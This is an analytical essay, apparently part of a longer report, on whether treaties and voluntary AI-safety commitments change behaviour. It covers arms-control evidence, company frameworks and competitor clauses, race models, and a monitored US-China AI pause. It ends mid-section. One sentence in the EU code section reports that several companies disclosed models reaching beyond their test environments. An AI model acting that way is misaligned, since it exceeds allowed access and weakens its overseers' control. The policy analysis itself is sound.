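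Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether commitments to the International Monetary Fund change governments' behavior, depending on the method they used. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had promised the Fund not to restrict payments for trade mostly kept their word. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that countries tended to make the promise once they were ready to keep it. When she used a model meant to infer the influence of unmeasured factors from which countries chose to sign, most of the promise's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Hopkins, in *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), matched countries that had made the promise with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. They accepted that even countries alike on every available measure don't sign at random, but pointed out that random signing would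 mean governments made commitments frivolously. Both methods depend on assumptions about unmeasured factors that the data cannot confirm.

Comparing members with outsiders also misses any benefit the treaty gives to both, such as greater security when their neighbours show restraint. If an outsider decides not to build a bomb because it feels more secure, the comparison makes the treaty look less effective, even though the treaty contributed to that decision.

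### What 224 studies found

The broadest attempt to add up the evidence is by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and found 224. Of these, 82 were good enough and detailed enough to combine in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. These covered 53 treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many of them had an enforcement mechanism:

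| Policy area | Measurable effect in the intended direction | Treaties with an enforcement mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Yes, consistently | 9 of 20 |
| Environment | No | 2 of 5 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security | No, in any of the four | 0 of 28 |

Some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, whereas joining the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring the terms.

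Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features that negotiators can include: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement showed any promise of improving results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier defines an enforcement mechanism as a provision for a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific sanction or consequence, such as fining a country or expelling it from a treaty body. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had defined enforcement more broadly to include governments naming and shaming each other.

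The finding doesn't show that threats of force make treaties work, because enforcement here means measures delivered by a legal body under the treaty, and these need not be coercive. Expelling a member, for example, usually only withdraws a benefit. Air strikes and sanctions that one government imposes on its own authority are coercive, but no such body delivers them, so they don't count as enforcement here.

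The synthesis also provides very little evidence about arms control. Only some of the 28 treaties in the last row concern security, and none of them has an enforcement mechanism. Outside trade and finance, the synthesis compares two environmental treaties that had enforcement with 31 other treaties that did not. Those two may differ from the rest in other ways, and governments may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. The synthesis also excludes treaties between two countries, such as the INF Treaty and New START, which are closer models for a bargain between the United States and China.

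Hoffman and colleagues combined outcomes as different as emissions and torture by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A large Z-statistic can mean either a large effect or a small effect measured precisely. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't prove there was none, especially for treaties meant to prevent rare events such as a nuclear war.

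Two other results are relevant to an agreement among a few rivals. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms so that everyone can accept them. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signing rather than from ratification or the date a treaty took effect. The researchers think the attention and contact that come with negotiation may change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. Alternatively, governments may sign just as they are changing course for their own reasons.

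### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and dozens more could afford to build them. Sceptics say that most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had already decided against the bomb, so the treaty did not cause their restraint.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested whether the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty reduced proliferation in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They reviewed 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no significant link. Their own study treats each country in each year as a separate case. They used countries' measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each was to have ratified the treaty, then matched members with non-members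 that had been about equally likely to ratify. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that it settles the matter. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they can't measure everything that affects whether a government wants a bomb. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding, but a government's private intentions could well be that strong. The CSIS analysis suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke's term for one that no available data can answer.

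The small number of cases is another weakness. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later gave them up. Researchers also disagree about when several others started or stopped trying to build them, and recoding a few cases can change a study's result.

Some of the credit may belong to the superpowers. In a 2015 paper, Coe and Vaynman argued that Washington and Moscow colluded to keep their own allies from getting nuclear weapons. West Germany may have stayed in the treaty because it worried more about losing American protection than about breaking a promise. CSIS replies that the treaty lasted beyond the Cold War. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s. But France and China joined as recognised nuclear powers and gave up no weapons, so Argentina and Brazil are better evidence.

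Sceptics also point out that the treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The treaty's defenders answer that inspectors tell governments when to act, and that governments can then impose sanctions or use force. The inspectors' reports on Iran from 2003 worked this way. But in Syria the agency largely missed a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Inspections have improved since they failed in Iraq. Before 1991 the agency mainly checked that a country's declared material was where it should be. It now also looks for undeclared material and sites, and more than 130 countries have accepted a protocol that gives it wider powers to do so.

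The treaty probably reduced proliferation, because it made weapons programmes harder to hide and easier to stop. The true effect is probably less than sixfold, since the most likely unmeasured factor is a lack of interest in the bomb, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is.

### Do countries break agreements because they can't comply or because they don't want to?

The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes thought it was usually a mistake for negotiators to insist on penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that governments mostly keep their agreements. A government helps to write the terms, so it rarely signs something directly opposed to its interests. Its officials then follow the rules routinely, because deciding again each year whether to comply would take a lot of work.

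When a country fell short, the Chayeses usually blamed vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. They recommended clearer rules, open reporting, patient discussion and practical help. Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them and are hard to apply consistently. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their verdict that putting such sanctions in treaties is "largely a waste of time".

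George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They agreed that compliance was high but thought this was often because treaties required so little. They thought an agreement should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose one treaty requires ten countries with equal arsenals to scrap 1 percent of their weapons, and all ten comply. A stricter treaty requires them to scrap 20 percent, and five comply while the other five scrap nothing. The stricter treaty still removes 10 percent of the total weapons, compared with 1 percent under the first.

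Deeper agreements usually give a cheater more to gain (a larger T − C in the repeated game). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that deep cooperation therefore needs stronger enforcement, and that evidence from shallow agreements can't refute this.

The superpowers' first agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The two sides largely respected the freeze while adding thousands of warheads. Many of the weapons that Bush and Gorbachev gave up in 1991 were ones their armed forces could do without.

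Hoffman and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Downs and his co-authors would expect enforcement to help and large negotiating groups to produce weak terms. They would also expect little from a human rights treaty that governments can sign for credit and then ignore. The Chayeses could reply that trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism, and that much of the effect seems to come from negotiation itself. But a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, so trade treaties carry a penalty even when the text doesn't specify one. The Chayeses' approach also depends on transparency and oversight, neither of which improved results outside trade and finance.

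The history of arms control suggests that the two theories explain different breaches. Neither incapacity nor vague wording explains the secret Soviet biological weapons programme or Russia's disguised tests of the 9M729 missile. But talks in the ABM Treaty's commission resolved several disputes over ambiguous activities, and American money helped former Soviet republics dispose of weapons they were willing to give up. When Russia was late in ending CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, it received a veiled threat and foreign money. Help works when a government wants to comply, but a government planning to cheat will also say it needs more time.

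### Can arms control work with a rival that wants to overturn the order?

David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, believes arms control is misconceived. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), he argues that American negotiators want stability, by which they mean preserving an international order that suits the United States, while Russia and China are building up their forces to replace that order. Limiting the build-up would defeat its purpose, so he expects neither government to sign an agreement unless it expects to cheat or gain an advantage.

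Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. Enemies need limits but can't agree on them, and friendly countries that could easily agree have no use for them. Here the selection effect counts against arms control, because a good record would show only that the parties were already getting along.

Trachtenberg also appeals to history. American officials hoped the ABM Treaty would remove Moscow's reason to build more missiles by leaving the United States almost no defences to overcome. But after signing it, the Soviet Union carried out its largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American ones. Russia later violated other agreements that the United States was keeping. Trachtenberg favours talking to both rivals but warns that hopes of a deal delay the new weapons America needs to deter them. The dispute over nuclear tests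 gives him some support. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that American officials allege China secretly carried out a nuclear explosion in 2020, and that Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

The best reply is that an agreement doesn't require shared goals, and a government can use one to compete with its rival. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer distinguishes three purposes. Some people want to reduce weapons and the influence of those who profit from them. Others want to limit weapons that reward striking first. A third group wants to hold back a dangerous rival while preserving its own side's lead. Maurer argues that successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once, and that their supporters can expect the benefits at different times.

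Maurer's main example is the same ABM Treaty. In 1969 the American missile defence programme survived in the Senate by one vote, so President Nixon could not be sure that Congress would keep paying for it. The treaty limited Soviet defences in return for limits on a system that Nixon might have lost anyway. The Soviet Union avoided a contest with American technology, and neither side had to approve of the other's plans for the world.

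This answers Trachtenberg's claim that opposed aims make agreement impossible, but it doesn't show that such agreements last. If both sides sign because each expects to come out ahead, one may find it was wrong, or its needs may change. The United States left the ABM Treaty once it wanted more missile defences, and Japan left the naval treaties when it no longer accepted a smaller fleet.

Trachtenberg's historical argument is weaker than it looks, because he can't know what would have happened without the treaties. The Soviet Union might have built even more missiles if it had faced large American defences. Supporters of arms control have the same problem. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but the Cold War ended during those years, and nobody can separate the effect of the treaties from the effect of better relations.

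Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, an American research institute, thought the treaties helped to improve those relations. Some critics cite the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which did not prevent the Second World War. Krepon (2012) replied that the nuclear treaties brought together powers that wanted to avoid war, and that nuclear weapons, unlike warships, are not useful for fighting one. States can more easily give up some of their weapons if nobody expects to use them. Frontier AI is more like warships in this respect, because it is useful to armies and businesses every day.

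## Do AI companies keep voluntary commitments when competitors do not?

AI companies have made safety promises to governments since 2023, mostly with no legal penalty for breaking them. As with treaties, a good record of keeping these promises may only show that companies promised what they would have done anyway. A careful company also has to worry about competitors that made no promises or didn't keep theirs.

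### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights from theft and sharing information about risks. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, but nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

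*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect employees who might steal its models. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

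The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think the early signers' ordinary business practices were already closer to what they promised.

The date of signing probably matters less than the kind of company. The six highest scorers, which averaged 74 percent, all signed in July and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Inflection, the only other July signer, scored 37 percent, below the September average.

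Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its individual scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

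A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. A company may guard its weights well and say little about it, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. Some high scores are weak evidence too, because many of the fourteen companies that got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images don't make models that produce either. The study also can't show whether any company changed its behaviour because of its commitment, or whether companies did less to keep their commitments when their competitors did less.

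### Who published a framework after Seoul?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are their own plans for measuring severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Four more companies joined later. The signers also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

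Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before they went to Seoul, so the promise they made there doesn't explain those. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better evidence that it had some effect, since they published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. xAI at first published only a draft and missed its own deadline for a final version (Wiggers 2025, *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*), though it finished one later.

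Twelve of the twenty signers eventually published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signers had published one. But seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises at home in 2024, so this doesn't show that Chinese companies reject such commitments altogether.

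The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. It found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them.

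Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish safety information about it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting after a release, so both sides could find some support in it.

### Clauses about careless competitors

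The Seoul promise not to release a model that is too dangerous has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company writes its own framework, and the three best-known developers have all added such an exception in some form. They revise these documents often, so the date of each version matters.

| Framework | What the company is reacting to | What it may change | Conditions |
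|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The safeguards it requires for that kind of risk | Confirm the facts; announce the change; don't meaningfully raise the overall risk; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Whether it follows its own protocols | None specified |
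| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | The safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivals press ahead without similar restraint | Whether it delays development | Delay only if it thinks it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant |

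Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went furthest, dropping an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that one-sided promises no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. Yet Anthropic announced its precautionary slowdown seven months later, which suggests that a company can hold back without a binding promise, at least for a while.

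The case for these clauses rests on marginal risk, the danger that one more system adds to what is already there. If a competitor has made a model that can help design a weapon freely available online, a second company that restricts access to its own loses customers and prevents very little harm.

That reasoning holds when one release makes a danger available to everyone, but not when each system adds a danger of its own. Suppose every careless company has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its model in a given year, independently of the others. With five such companies, the chance of at least one accident is almost 10 percent, and the fifth company adds nearly as much danger as the first. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards in a case like this, provided the company is honest with itself about which case it is in.

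### Reciprocity or permission?

A competitor clause might look like reciprocity, since tit for tat also answers bad behaviour with bad behaviour. The comparison has some merit, because a company may cut corners to release its product first, and it has less to gain if it knows that its competitors will then speed up too.

But a matching response deters a cheater only if the cheater suffers from it. When OpenAI weakens its safeguards, most of the added risk falls on the public. A small laboratory that gives its models away, or a foreign one that sells mainly at home, might not mind. The clauses also apply to companies that never promised anything, and they offer a careless competitor nothing for improving. None of the four versions contains a promise to restore the old safeguards if the competitor adopts some.

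If enough companies follow the rule, the least careful one sets the standard. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, five companies stand at 90, and a sixth releases a comparable model at 40. Under OpenAI's conditions, each of the five could drop to 41. Without the condition that a company stay more protective than its competitor, each could drop to 40 or below. If the sixth company then drops to 20, the others could lower theirs again. OpenAI says it included the condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only keeps the other companies slightly above the least protective one.

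So these clauses mostly give companies permission to relax their safeguards. Companies could fairly easily make them more reciprocal. A company could name the competitor and the missing safeguard, allow a few weeks for a response, relax only the matching protection, and state in advance what would restore it. Alternatively, it could promise to adopt a burdensome safeguard once certain named competitors commit to it too. The minimum-membership clauses in the environmental treaties work this way. Google DeepMind's wording comes close, but it doesn't specify which competitors, or how many, would be enough.

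### What signing the EU code is worth

The European Union's AI Act binds every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with it. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. A company that signs this last chapter agrees to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, and report to the European Commission on its models and any serious incidents.

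In return, signers get less paperwork and more legal certainty, because the Commission checks them mainly against the code. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods satisfy the law, and the Commission has warned that such companies can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signers that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

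The code is an incentive by the definition used for states, since a company that refuses it faces the same law it would face without the code. This is less clear if the Commission scrutinizes companies more closely because they refused. The law behind the code is coercive, and signing would bring companies little benefit without that law.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. No leading Chinese developer was on the initial list. Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it agreed to give one to a regulator.

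Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Two of the three signed the code and one refused, so the Commission's treatment of them may soon show other companies how much signing benefits them.

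### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed an accord of fewer than 400 words with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an outside auditor, and to put a committee of independent board members in charge of following up problems. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote much of the accord, and companies rarely draft promises they would find hard to keep.

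Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for signers that fall short. In principle, such a company should fear that Congress will turn the promises into law, a possibility the accord mentions. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology, which makes the threat of regulation less believable. They also noted that the companies were already doing some of what they had promised. OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

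The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the six companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold its first board review. These dates improve on the promises of 2023 because anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five steps is to publish their findings.

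The US government hasn't helped outsiders check whether companies keep their commitments either. In August 2026, it declined to publish its voluntary framework for testing AI models before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

The Paris Call, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, has more signers and broader promises. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent testing "where appropriate", and to be able to shut their models down, including during training. Governments and companies agreed to share warnings about serious incidents and to explore whether they need a new way to do so. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains no deadlines or penalties. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks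 enforcement.

The Dutch government lists nine companies and nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted ten companies and six countries, so the list may have changed after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul framework by December 2025 | EU code at launch | White House, 2026 | Paris Call |
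|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Published | Signed | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | Published | Signed | No | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Published | Signed | No | No |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Refused | Signed | No |
| xAI | No | Published late | Safety chapter only | Signed, through SpaceX | No |
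| Mistral | No | None | Signed | No | Signed |
| Zhipu | No | None | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all of the voluntary commitments. At least one serious competitor stayed out of each, so a company that wanted to relax its safeguards could easily cite a competitor's absence as a reason.

### What models of an AI race find

Since 2020 the computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have studied this situation with evolutionary game theory, in which simulated developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns the most. In their basic model, from *To Regulate or Not* (2020), two developers race for a prize. A developer that cuts corners moves faster than a careful one but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

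In a simplified example that ignores costs and small earnings along the way, the prize is worth 100 a year, averaged over the length of the race, and a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. Two careful developers have an even chance of winning, so each can expect 50 a year. A careless developer always beats a careful one and finishes sooner, which raises the prize's yearly value to 150, but a 50 percent risk of disaster reduces the expected value to 75. If both are careless, each can expect half of that, or 37.5.

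| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 75 | 37.5 |

If a careless developer is *s* times as fast as a careful one, two developers do better together by both being careful when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/*s*. But the simulated developers learn to be careful only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, developers cut corners when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, even though they would all be better off if nobody did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

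A penalty can close this gap. In the table, the penalty for cutting corners must exceed 25 if the developer's rival is careful and 37.5 if it is not. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the fine must exceed 75. A reward of just over 37.5 for each careful developer has the same effect, but someone has to pay it to both developers every year, while a fine that deters them both never has to be collected.

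*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han et al., 2021) nevertheless offers an argument for rewards, because penalties can do harm when the real risk is low. With a 20 percent risk, two careless developers in the example each get a payoff of 60, and a fine that forces them to be careful lowers it to 50. Rewards that help careful developers move faster don't have this drawback.

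This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless developer. If each disaster also harmed other people by more than 50 on the same scale, the two careless developers would do more harm than good even at a 20 percent risk, and the fine would be worth having. For the catastrophes that worry AI companies, the harm to others would be vastly greater. The models also assume that developers can learn over many races by copying the winners, which is impossible if the first race ends in catastrophe.

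*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), by the same group, examines an approach closer to what governments have tried. Developers choose whether to promise to act safely, and only those that break a promise are punished. In a short race, this led to good outcomes across the full range of risks the researchers considered. The White House accord and the Paris Call are also voluntary, but they don't punish developers for breaking their promises.

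Openness between competitors can increase risk. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that trade safety for speed, and found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut safety to catch up. This suggests that companies should share information about safeguards and accidents more readily than about their next model's capabilities, though in practice it is hard to reveal one without hinting at the other.

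Inspectors need incentives too. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and Han modelled private inspectors whom a government pays to check developers. Paying them only a bounty for each offender they catch fails, because if thorough inspections make every developer careful, the inspectors earn nothing and stop being thorough. The researchers recommend always paying inspectors unless they are found to have missed something they should have caught, which requires someone to check their work. Suppose the fee is 10 and a thorough inspection costs 2. A lazy inspector saves 2 but risks losing 10, so being thorough is more profitable if the government would discover the lapse more than one time in five.

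There is good evidence from outside AI that auditors' independence matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The six companies in the White House accord are each due to hire their own auditor by the end of December.

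## How long could a voluntary AI pause between the United States and China hold?

A government can hold all its own companies to one safety rule, but rival governments then have the same problem with each other that the companies had. Plan A, the July 2026 scenario used earlier to illustrate the four ways of not complying, is an unusually detailed proposal for dealing with this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

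### What Plan A asks of each country

In the scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, and the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to prevent it. Each country publicly declares its computing power, and all training of new models stops while they negotiate the rules. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario and so is not a neutral source, describes the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Inspectors from both countries watch the few factories that make AI chips and check that new chips go only to licensed data centres. The governments trace older chips through customer records and move them to the same sites, where each side's auditors can check the other's monitoring equipment. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips.

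Training then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate. Companies have to publish their algorithms but keep their models' weights secret. During the pause from 2035 to 2040, both countries use models as capable as top human experts to work on alignment, the problem of reliably giving AI the goals people intend.

China is behind in the scenario, so it prefers an enforced tie to a race it expects to lose. The United States can slow down without fearing that China will use the time to overtake it. Both countries reduce the risk of losing control of AI and share in the economic growth from the permitted models.

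AI 2040 Plan A has an end date because its authors don't expect any such deal to last. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them pointing out that the START treaties fell apart after thirty years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* says they put the chance that their own deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

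### Why catching up takes longer than the lag suggests

Gan modeled how long a pause like this could last if both countries had to prefer it to racing. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma at the start come from the same model. It starts with the time a follower needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Suppose the leader is 60 units ahead and both countries advance by 10 units a month, so the follower is six months behind. The follower gets 2 of its 10 units from its own research and 8 from diffusion of the leader's methods. If diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, it slows as the gap narrows. When the leader pauses, the follower at first gains 10 units a month. By the time the gap is 30 units, it gains only 6 a month, and at the end only the 2 from its own research. It catches up after about 12 months, twice its original lag.

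In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/δ. Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. In the example, δ is 8/60 and *u* is 4. In Gan's full version, research also speeds up as models improve, and diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. This version takes the 12-month catch-up time as an input. The AI Futures Project suggested that figure and a six-month lag, and the model calculates how much diffusion would make the two consistent.

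A leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower overtook it. In the simulation, such a pause cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent in a full-speed race to 29 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent, but together they can pause for longer, which reduces the risk to 7 percent at 24 months and 2.3 percent at 36. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced level in the model also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme runs to completion, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent.

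### How much monitoring deters a breakout?

As at the start, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause (C) and 1.0 if both race (R). If one country breaks out and the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 (T) and the second gets 0.6 (S). If the second country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with R. Its threat to restart is believable because 1.0 is better than 0.6.

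The two countries choose a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a secret programme if there were one. At *m* = 0.05, for example, they would take 20 months on average. Because the findings come at random, the chance that inspectors miss the programme throughout a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). A country does at least as well by complying as by cheating if:

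C ≥ e^(−*mw*)T + (1 − e^(−*mw*))R

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The temptation to break out, written ξ (xi), is ln(2.2/1.5) here, or about 0.383. At the start of the pause the follower's window is 12 months, so *m* must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it within the window.

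A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. Compared with complying, it gets 0.7 more if it escapes detection and 1.5 less if the other side catches it. Its average payoff is therefore about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, the same as complying. In the repeated game, a cheater weighed this year's gain against many later years of lost cooperation. Here all the gains and losses fall within one review period, so the result doesn't depend on how patient a government is.

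At this level of monitoring, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time. The inspections work by deterring a government with these payoffs from trying, and they offer little protection against one that values victory more or misjudges its chances. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

### What will both countries pay for?

Monitoring costs each country η (eta) for every unit of *m*. Neither will agree to pay more than it gains from cooperation, so C − η*m* must be at least R. This sets the upper limit:

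*m* ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27, which makes the limit 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both limits can hold only if the response window is at least ηξ/(C − R), which is 6.9 months. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so an agreement is possible, though monitoring uses up more than half of the gain from cooperating. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, a breakout launched then would have about a 51 percent chance of success. To lower that to 10 percent, inspections would have to cost less than a third of what is assumed.

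### Why the response window shrinks

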